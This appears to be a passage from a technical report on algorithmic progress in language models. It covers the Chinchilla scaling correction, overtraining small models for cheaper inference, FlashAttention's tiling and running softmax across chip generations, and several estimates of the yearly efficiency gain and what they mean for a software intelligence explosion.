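The original confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was narrow enough to suggest an error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original constants also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20 and Chinchilla itself used 20. The new fit also gives about 20. For Chinchilla's budget, the optimum under the new fit is 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion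 tokens, close to what DeepMind used.

The correction therefore strengthens the rule but shrinks the saving:

| Constants | Gopher's predicted loss | Chinchilla's predicted loss | Cheapest match for Gopher | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.993 | 1.937 | 16 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 3.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.967 | 1.921 | 23 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 3.1 times |
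| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.000 | 1.974 | 47 billion parameters, 0.9 trillion tokens | 2.0 times |

The original fit implies a saving of 3 to 4 times, but the best available constants imply a saving of only about 2 times. With the corrected constants, the new division should have lowered the loss by 1.3%. On the web pages in the Pile, Chinchilla's error per byte was 3.5% lower than Gopher's. The comparison is rough because the texts are different, but it suggests that some of the improvement came from other changes to Chinchilla's training.

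The formula is still an approximation. At budgets of $10^{26}$ FLOP and above, the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) proposed a different formula that had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting the loss of larger models in one set of training runs, though it was barely better in the most distant extrapolations.

### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

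DeepMind attributed the difference between the two results to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. Shorter runs ended with the learning rate still high, which made their losses higher than they needed to be.

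Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that it accounted for little of the difference. They began with a setup close to the one from 2020 and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on a large collection of web text.

| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
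|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Use a constant learning rate after warm-up, but tune it and other training settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88. They then lowered it to 0.73 to allow for one of these problems, the use of the same large batch of text per update at every model size.

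The last layer turns a token's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 study left this layer out when it counted computation. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the layer accounts for about 90% of the computation in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained. Leaving it out made small models appear to need much less computation than they did, so the best model size seemed smaller at low budgets and seemed to rise faster as the budget grew.

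The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 study it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. Some small models should have finished training before then, but they needed extra text to get through the warm-up. This inflated the estimate of the best amount of text at small budgets, so that amount appeared to grow slowly as budgets increased.

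Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They left the embedding parameters (those that convert tokens to and from vectors) out of the Chinchilla formula and calculated that a study using only models as small as those of 2020 would find an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

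Both studies found that the counting method was the largest single cause. Pearce and Song treat it as nearly the whole explanation because they start from the adjusted figure of 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues also explain the original 0.88. Both studies trace the problem to errors that are large in small models and shrink in big ones. The 2020 team extrapolated from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters to budgets thousands of times larger, where a modest error in the exponent became serious.

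### A gain that developers can collect only once

Chinchilla's discovery corrected an error, so the gain depends on how large the error had become. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted the 2020 rule as recommending 4.68 billion parameters at $10^{21}$ FLOP. Extending the rule from there, and comparing it with the best division under the corrected constants, gives the following compute-equivalent gains:

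| Training compute | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens under the 2020 rule | Gain from the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 1.1 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 135 billion | 123 billion | 2.2 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 3.9 trillion | 430 billion | 7.7 |

By this measure, the gain from Chinchilla scaling depends strongly on scale, but it grows only because the old rule gets worse as budgets increase. A developer who kept to the old rule until 2026 would be wasting most of a large budget, but would have had nothing further to gain from the discovery after switching in 2022. The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. At Gopher's budget, the 2020 rule implies about 440 billion parameters, so Gopher was still too large but smaller than the rule recommended. Chinchilla scaling therefore gives a gain of a factor of 3.3 over the rule and 2.0 over what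 DeepMind had done.

Once a developer's split between model size and training data is close to optimal, improving it further saves little compute. With the corrected constants, a model twice the optimal size needs only about 19% more compute to reach the same loss. Better data or a new architecture may move the optimum, but finding it again would save a little compute rather than double efficiency a second time.

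Chinchilla gives only limited support to the argument for an intelligence explosion. It shows that an expensive mistake can go uncorrected for two years in a field full of capable researchers, and automated researchers might find others like it. Porian and colleagues recovered the correct rule with less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute, though they already knew the answer and tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter. But each such mistake can be fixed only once, and a feedback loop that keeps accelerating needs a continuing supply of discoveries. Correcting one error provides no evidence about how many others remain.

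### Why developers train past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A model needs about $2N$ FLOP to process each token, so a smaller model is cheaper every time someone uses it. It can reach the same loss if the developer trains it on enough extra text. With the corrected constants, these three models would all match Chinchilla's predicted loss:

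| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | FLOP per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | $3.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ |

Halving the model adds $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to training and saves $7 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP on each token, so the savings offset the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens. If OpenAI can generate around $10^{13}$ tokens a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate, it could generate that many in about six hours. Halving the model again would add much more training compute, and below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough to match the original model's performance.

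Meta trained its small Llama models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla recommended, and the ratio rose with each generation. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports about 143 tokens per parameter for the smallest first-generation model and 286 for the smallest second-generation one. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. The survey describes this as a deliberate choice to produce a small model that is cheap to run.

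The reasons had become stronger by 2025 and 2026. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which multiplies the tokens per question. Post-training on math and programming problems also requires a model to generate many attempted solutions, so cheap generation saves money even before the model has any users. In mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on whether one counts all parameters or only those active for each token. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use every parameter for every token, so it does not apply directly to mixture-of-experts models.

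If the corrected formula holds at such extreme ratios, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would have matched Llama 3 8B's loss with 5.5 times less training compute. Generating each token would have taken more than four times as much compute. The exact figures are doubtful, because a scaling law can fail at ratios unlike those in the data it was fitted to. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs that all had the same ratio, and the fitted formula explained on average only 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios.

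Judged by training compute alone, the division for Llama 3 8B was thus more wasteful than the one for Gopher, but Meta chose it on purpose. Any measure of algorithmic progress that compares loss only with training compute will count this choice as inefficiency. Halving the FLOP a model needs per token also lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips, so a company that wanted a large workforce of automated researchers would have good reason to use extra compute to train a smaller model.

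## FlashAttention and faster use of hardware

The transformer and Chinchilla scaling both reduced the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. FlashAttention slightly increases that number but makes training faster, because a GPU running ordinary attention spends much of its time waiting for data.

### Fast and slow memory

A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. In Nvidia's A100, a leading data-centre chip when FlashAttention appeared, the large memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) holds 40 to 80 gigabytes. The small one (SRAM) sits inside the chip's 108 processing units, with 192 kilobytes in each, or about 21 megabytes in total. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives speeds of 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second for HBM and about 19 for SRAM.

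The A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second when it multiplies matrices. If data arrives from memory at 2 terabytes per second, the chip has to do about 156 operations on every byte to reach that speed. Large matrix multiplications can do this because they use each number many times. The softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, does only a few operations per number, so its speed depends mostly on how fast memory supplies the data.

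Standard attention code works in three stages:

1. Multiply the queries by the keys and write the scores to slow memory.
2. Read the scores back, apply the softmax and write the weights to slow memory.
3. Read the weights back, multiply them by the values and write the output.

With $n$ tokens, the scores and the weights each fill an $n \times n$ matrix. In GPT-2, $n$ is 1,024 and each query has $d = 64$ entries, so one head's queries contain 65,536 numbers, while its score matrix contains more than a million. Most of the memory traffic comes from moving the score and weight matrices back and forth, although the next layer needs only the output, which is the same size as the queries.

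### Attention in blocks

FlashAttention never writes the matrix of attention scores or the matrix of softmax weights to slow memory. It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in fast memory, then computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum of values for one block before loading the next. This technique, called tiling, is easy for matrix multiplication. It is harder for the softmax, which divides every weight by a total over the whole row, because the program doesn't know that total until it has processed the last block.

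Softmax code also subtracts the row's largest score from every score before taking exponentials, because $e^{89}$ is already too big for an ordinary 32-bit number. The subtraction cancels out in the division. But the largest score also isn't available until every score in the row has been computed.

The solution is a running softmax. For each query, the program keeps the largest score so far ($m$), the sum of exponentials so far ($\ell$) and the weighted sum of values so far ($a$). When a new block arrives with scores $s_i$ and values $v_i$, it updates them:

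$$m_{\text{new}} = \max(m, \max_i s_i)$$

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = e^{m - m_{\text{new}}}\,\ell + \sum_i e^{s_i - m_{\text{new}}}$$

$$a_{\text{new}} = e^{m - m_{\text{new}}}\,a + \sum_i e^{s_i - m_{\text{new}}}\,v_i$$

The factor $e^{m - m_{\text{new}}}$ rescales the old totals to the new maximum. After the last block, the output is $a / \ell$.

Suppose that one query has scores of 2, 1, 3 and 0 with four tokens, whose values are 10, 20, 30 and 40 (single numbers here, vectors in a real model). With two tokens per block, the calculation is:

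| | $m$ | $\ell$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 2 | $1 + e^{-1} = 1.368$ | $10 + 20e^{-1} = 17.36$ |
| After block 2 | 3 | $1.368e^{-1} + 1 + e^{-3} = 1.553$ | $17.36e^{-1} + 30 + 40e^{-3} = 38.38$ |

The output is 38.38 / 1.553, or 24.7. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives the same output, with weights of 0.237, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.032.

The two methods are algebraically identical, but their results can differ slightly because computers round numbers at every step. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) investigated whether the extra rescaling could add rounding errors when training text-to-image models. Dao and colleagues found no visible effect in language models, as their GPT-2 training curves matched those of other implementations.

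The techniques behind FlashAttention already existed. Milakov and Gimelshein had published the running softmax in 2018, and Rabe and Staats had used it in 2021 to reduce the memory that attention needs. Dao and colleagues combined such techniques in a single GPU program designed to minimise transfers to and from slow memory.

### Recalculating instead of storing

Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works back through the network to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass needs the attention weights again, so standard code stores the whole $n \times n$ matrix. FlashAttention stores only the output and the final $m$ and $\ell$ for each query, and recalculates the weights block by block in fast memory.

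The backward pass therefore needs five matrix multiplications instead of four. In a test with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, the number of operations in attention rose by 13%. But traffic with slow memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the total time for the forward and backward passes fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Dao and colleagues also proved how the traffic grows. If $M$ is the number of entries that fit in fast memory (at least $d$ and at most $nd$), then apart from constant factors:

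$$\text{standard: } nd + n^2 \qquad\qquad \text{FlashAttention: } \frac{n^2 d^2}{M}$$

Each block holds on the order of $M/d$ keys and values, so there are about $nd/M$ blocks. For each block, the program goes through all the queries and outputs, which takes on the order of $nd$ transfers. Multiplying the number of blocks by the transfers per block gives the bound. With $d = 64$ and $M = 50{,}000$, $d^2/M$ is about one-twelfth, close to the ninefold reduction in the test.

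No exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of fast memory in that range. As *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out, both traffic and computation remain quadratic in the length of the text. Only the memory required becomes linear. In practice, traffic stops limiting speed once the blocks are large enough. When the team enlarged them, the forward pass got faster only up to about 256 tokens per block, beyond which other factors, such as arithmetic, limited its speed.

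### Speed-ups by model and text length

The 2022 BERT and GPT-2 runs used eight A100 GPUs. The speed-up in the table is for training the whole model, including the parts that FlashAttention does not change.

| Model | Text length (tokens) | Compared with | Training time before | With FlashAttention | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 512 | Nvidia's record-setting code | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15 |
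| GPT-2 small | 1K | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 1K | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1K | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1K | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 |
| Long-Range Arena (a set of long-text tests) | 1K–4K | Standard attention | – | – | 2.4 |

Switching from Hugging Face's popular, easy-to-use code to Megatron-LM, which Nvidia had written for speed, halved the training time for GPT-2 small. FlashAttention's headline speedup of 3.5 times is relative to the slower Hugging Face code, and its speedup over Megatron-LM was about 1.7 times.

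Text length matters just as much. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, measured the training speed of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, in trillions of operations per second on each A100:

| Text length | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 |
| 8K tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 |

Version 1 of FlashAttention made training 1.3 times as fast at 2,000 tokens and 2.4 times as fast at 8,000. A faster program for attention helps much more with long texts because the $n^2$ part of attention makes up a larger share of the operations. The approximation $C \approx 6ND$ leaves this part out, but Dao's more complete formula includes it. For a model of this size (24 layers and vectors of 2,048 entries), the $n^2$ part accounts for about 13% of the operations at 2,000 tokens and 38% at 8,000.

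FlashAttention also makes longer texts possible. At 64,000 tokens, one head's attention weights for one text would fill 8.6 gigabytes, and 16 heads would need 137 gigabytes, more memory than an A100 has. FlashAttention instead stores only a few extra numbers per query. Dao and colleagues used it to train a transformer on Path-X, a test in which the model reads an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and decides whether a line connects two points. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than guessing, but this one scored 61.4%. The benefit was smaller on ordinary text. Training GPT-2 small on passages of 4,000 tokens took 3.6 days, less than Megatron-LM needed for passages of 1,000 tokens, and the loss was about 0.04 lower.

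### Four versions on three chips

The first version still used the chip poorly. It reached only 25–40% of the A100's top speed, whereas good code for plain matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. Dao's second version, about twice as fast, made three main changes:

- It removed some of the operations outside matrix multiplication, such as dividing by $\ell$ after every block. The A100 performs these at one-sixteenth of the speed.
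- It spread a single long text over many processing units. Version 1 had given each head of each text to one unit, so two texts with 16 heads would have occupied only 32 of the 108.
- It changed how groups of threads within a unit share the work, so that in the forward pass they no longer exchange partial results.

Then Nvidia changed the chip. The table gives the highest speeds reported for each version with 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second.

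| Version | Chip | Chip's top speed | Speed reached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 312 | – | up to 50% (forward pass) |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | 230 | 73% |
| 2 (2023) | H100 | about 1,000 | 335 | 34% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | about 1,000 | 740 | 75% |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% |

The drop from 73% to 34% slightly overstates the loss, because the H100 speed for version 2 covers both the forward and backward passes, and the backward pass is usually slower. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) reports that running different kinds of work at the same time makes it 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2, also with 16-bit numbers. The figure of 740 comes from Modular, an AI software company.

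PyTorch's developers explain that version 3 does not run on the B200 because Nvidia replaced the matrix multiplication instructions it relied on. Nvidia also doubled the speed of matrix multiplication per clock cycle but left the speed of exponentials unchanged. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FlashAttention-4* that for 128 queries and 128 keys with 128 entries each, a B200 spends 1,024 clock cycles on matrix multiplication and another 1,024 on exponentials. An H100 would need 2,048 cycles for the multiplication and the same 1,024 for the exponentials, so these could easily run during the multiplication.

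Version 4 therefore calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on circuits meant for ordinary arithmetic. It also skips the rescaling in the running softmax unless the correction would exceed a factor of 256. This doesn't affect the result, because $\ell$ and $a$ still share a scale, which the final division cancels. In the backward pass, the bottleneck was moving data to and from fast memory, which took 30% more cycles than the multiplications. Pairs of processing units now share some of the data, which cuts the excess to about 5%.

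FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, until Nvidia adopted many of the same techniques in newer releases of cuDNN, which caught up.

### A gain in time but not in FLOP

FlashAttention saves chip time but not operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1, or slightly less because it recalculates some values. Conversely, many approximate forms of attention published before 2022 needed far fewer operations but ran no faster in practice.

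Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure progress in FLOP in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, so they leave out FlashAttention. They list it among advances that save time and energy without changing the FLOP count, and they regard missing such advances as a limitation of any single measure of efficiency.

Sanderson and colleagues also give FlashAttention a formal gain of 1, but they report a practical speed-up of 2 to 4 times and call the discovery "compute-independent", meaning that it helps at every scale. In their own runs, training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes for a model with about 50 million parameters (a speed-up of 1.3 times) and from 484 to 320 minutes for one with 110 million (1.5 times). The 2 to 4 times figure is for attention alone, so it shouldn't go into a table of whole-model gains. The runs show that FlashAttention helps without much hardware, but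 they cover only two small models, so they can't show that the gain stays constant as models grow.

The arithmetic is the same in both papers, but only one reports savings in chip time. A forecast that includes those savings must not count them again as growth in compute.

### Is there a ceiling?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that optimisations like FlashAttention can't contribute to an exponential trend for long, because a chip can't exceed 100% of its top speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. He guesses that optimisation on fixed hardware might yield a 20-fold gain over a hasty first attempt, and a 3-fold gain over code that engineers have already improved for many months. He does not believe it could yield a 10-fold gain in two years, 100-fold in four and 1,000-fold in six.

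The record of attention on any one chip fits this well. Version 1 ran at 25–40% of the chip's top speed, so it could become at most 2.5 to 4 times faster, and version 2 achieved about half of that. Version 4 runs at 71%, so it can become at most 1.4 times faster. If attention takes up 40% of a training run, reaching the top speed would shorten the run by only 11%. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft, September 2026) reports an average improvement of 7.3% over version 4 on the B200. For the kind of attention that language models use, in which tokens can't draw on later ones, the backward pass became 8% faster and the forward pass 1.5% slower. People are still looking for further improvements, and in *AVO* (2026) AI agents do the searching.

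One reply is that the gap keeps reopening. Version 2 reached 73% of the top speed on earlier hardware but only about a third on the H100, and version 3 could not be used on the B200. New forms of attention also reopen the gap, because each needs its own fast program. Byrnes accepts this and quotes the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

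But even when new chips reopen the gap, software can't exceed their top speed. From FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to FlashAttention-4 on the B200, the speed of attention increased by a factor of 7.0, while the chips' top speed increased by a factor of 7.2. Three years of work therefore kept the share of the hardware in use roughly constant. Byrnes gives an example of how easily such work is counted twice. A company uses 60% of its chips' top speed, buys more chips, falls to 40% because they are harder to coordinate, and then improves its code until it is back at 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as fast, but multiplying that by the growth in chips overestimates the total gain.

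A software intelligence explosion by definition runs on a constant stock of hardware, so the chips' top speed is a decisive limit on gains from using them faster. Going from 30% to 90% of that speed triples the chips' output, however many discoveries it takes. Automated engineers could get there sooner, and the extra capacity would let a company run up to three times as many of them, but further optimization would then gain almost nothing. New model designs could still require optimization on old chips, though much of that work would only prevent a good design from running slowly.

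If hardware keeps improving, the gains can continue indefinitely, at a pace set mostly by new chips. Automation would then help by shortening the period in which a new chip runs at a third of its top speed. Better tools already help a little. Zadouri and colleagues wrote version 4 in a Python-based system, which cut the forward-pass program's compile time from 55 seconds to 2.5, so engineers can test changes sooner.

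The effect of longer texts is harder to bound. Limits on chip speed don't determine how much a model can learn to do with a whole book or a large program in its context, and neither FLOP nor chip-hours measure that gain.

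## How fast algorithms have improved in total

The transformer, Chinchilla scaling and FlashAttention are three of many changes developers made to their methods over the same years. Testing each change separately would take a huge number of training runs, so researchers usually estimate the combined effect by comparing models from different dates.

Researchers measure how fast algorithms have improved in two main ways. One is to pick a fixed result, such as the accuracy of a well-known older model, and track how much training compute was needed to reach it over time. The other is to fit a scaling law that includes the date, which separates the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

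### Following a fixed result

In 2020, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute was needed to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012. Ho and colleagues report that they retrained popular later designs and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute required fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, which means it halved every 15 months.

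Ho and colleagues tried the same thing with language models in their 2024 paper. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but for Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, it halved only every 14.9 months. For Gopher, it halved every 6.9 months. The estimates depended heavily on the target, and few later models with known training compute performed close enough to any one target to be useful, so the researchers relied mainly on a fitted formula.

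In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast algorithms for image recognition had improved. Their estimate works out to a factor of 2.5 a year, with an 80% interval of 1.8 to 6.0. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses it as a starting point for forecasts.

### Adding time to a scaling law

For language models, Ho and colleagues collected about 400 results from more than 200 papers, plus 25 models that they tested themselves. About 230 included all the information they needed: the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. Two of the collections are Wikipedia articles, and the third, the Penn Treebank, is mostly newspaper text. To stop a few papers from dominating, the main analysis used at most three models per paper.

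The formula is the Chinchilla scaling law with one change. It replaces the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ with "effective" amounts that grow each year:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ is a reference date. If $g_N$ is positive, a model with 100 million parameters published in 2020 predicts text as well as a larger model published in 2015. Similarly, if $g_D$ is positive, a model published in 2020 predicts text as well as a 2015 model trained on more text.

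The fit gives $g_N$ as about 0.06 a year and $g_D$ as about 0.90. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so the two rates add up to 0.96. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of $e^{0.96}$, or 2.6, each year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.7 months. Refitting the formula to resampled data gives the paper's headline figure, a median halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is equivalent to a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). Epoch AI later gave a much wider interval, 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

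The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The total is more reliable than its parts. When one of $g_N$ and $g_D$ came out high, the other came out low, so neither was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. The formula also can't separate improvements in how models use text from improvements in the text itself.

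Progress did not clearly speed up or slow down. Splitting the data at the start of 2017 made progress look much faster in the later period, but splits at 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2020 showed only small differences between the two periods.

### From eight months to 22,000 times

Ho and colleagues calculate that better pretraining methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. The period starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the data with known training compute dates from that year.

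The figure depends heavily on the halving time. At 8.4 months, nine years of progress gives about a 7,400-fold gain. The paper's figure of 22,000 uses a shorter halving time of 7.8 months, and even then requires nearly nine and a half years of progress. Over nine years, the confidence interval runs from about a 190-fold gain, with a halving time of 14.3 months, to about a 17-million-fold gain, with a halving time of 4.5 months. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, although researchers in 2014 didn't train models on budgets large enough for such a comparison.

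According to the paper, training compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying this by the gain from better methods gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. That is 10.3 orders of magnitude, of which training compute accounts for about 6, or 58%, and better methods for the rest.

A separate calculation divides the actual fall in loss among its sources. Each source's share depends on the order in which they are added, since better methods may look more valuable if they are added before the extra compute than after it. The researchers therefore averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order, a technique from game theory called Shapley values. On this measure, 60–95% of the improvement came from larger models and more text, and 5–40% from better methods. Methods contributed 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a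 2016 LSTM, but only 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 a year later. The smaller share does not necessarily mean that methods improved more slowly after 2018, because spending on compute rose much faster.

The transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of the total 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The formula gives almost the same gain, 6.6-fold, for compute budgets a thousand times smaller, largely because it assumes that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. Experiments on individual discoveries suggest that much of the 22,000-fold gain depends on scale.

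### Later estimates

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a narrow measure, and by 2025 developers cared more about benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Any one benchmark is too hard for old models and soon too easy for new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them, with 1,324 scores from 179 models, by giving every model a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D_b$:

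$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and $s_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that never took the same test can therefore be compared on one capability scale, where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

To find the rate of software progress, the paper relates capability to training compute $F$:

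$$C_m = k \ln F + b$$

The slope $k$ is the benefit of more compute with the same methods, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated an average $k$ of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would mean multiplying it by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

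The weak point is $k$, which was estimated from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, but Llama 3.1 implies 20 times, and the team could not explain why. When compute appears to help less, the formula attributes more of the improvement to software. With confidence intervals included, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year.

Other methods applied to the same data give different estimates. Estimating $k$ from all models at once gives a factor of 2.7 per year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes gains from better methods to compute. A simple regression on compute and date gives a factor of 20 per year. Following fixed levels of capability gives a median of 10, with individual results between 2 and 400.

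Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used the fixed-result method on models from 2023 to 2025. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the lines gives 57 times a year, and the median gives 16. Taking other studies into account as well, he estimates 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

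Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba can make algorithmic progress look very fast. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction a year. However, the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the extra compute it uses to answer offsets some of the saving in training.

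Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fitted a statistical model and got a much lower figure of 3× a year, according to a list of estimates that Epoch AI published in February 2026. Anson Ho, who wrote the list and led the 2024 and 2025 papers, put his best guess at about 10× a year, counting post-training compute as well. He gave an 80% interval of 2× to 50× and warned that his guess might change from day to day.

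| Estimate | Period | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 2012–2019 | Fixed result, retrained models | 1.7 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (images) | Up to 2022 | Fitted formula | 2.5 | 1.8–6.0 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Capability against compute | 6 | 1–50 (across Llama generations) |
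| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Fixed result | 10 | 2–400 (range of results) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Fixed result | 16 or 57 | 2–200 (80%, around his overall guess of 20) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | – | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

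The newer estimates are mostly higher, but this doesn't prove that progress sped up. The 2024 paper measured only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect post-training and data chosen to teach particular skills.

Scher also measures a different quantity, which he calls catch-up progress. This is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that already has the capability. A company trying to build the most capable model yet has neither advantage. An intelligence explosion would need progress at that frontier, so the figures of 16 and 57 probably overstate the relevant rate.

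### Few models and targeted benchmarks

All these methods need each model's date, performance and an estimate of its training compute (or of its size and data), and leading companies often keep their compute secret. Scher's data includes 80 models, but each line in his weighted average passes through only three to eight of them.

With so few data points, a single model can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of $5^{12}$, or 244 million. One of Scher's trend lines implies a gain of 30,000 times a year because it starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level a week later with far less compute. That gap reflects an inefficient method used for Grok 3 or wrong estimates of compute, not a year's worth of discoveries made in a week. Scher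 found that the line was still very steep without Grok 3, and that his overall results barely changed when he dropped both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

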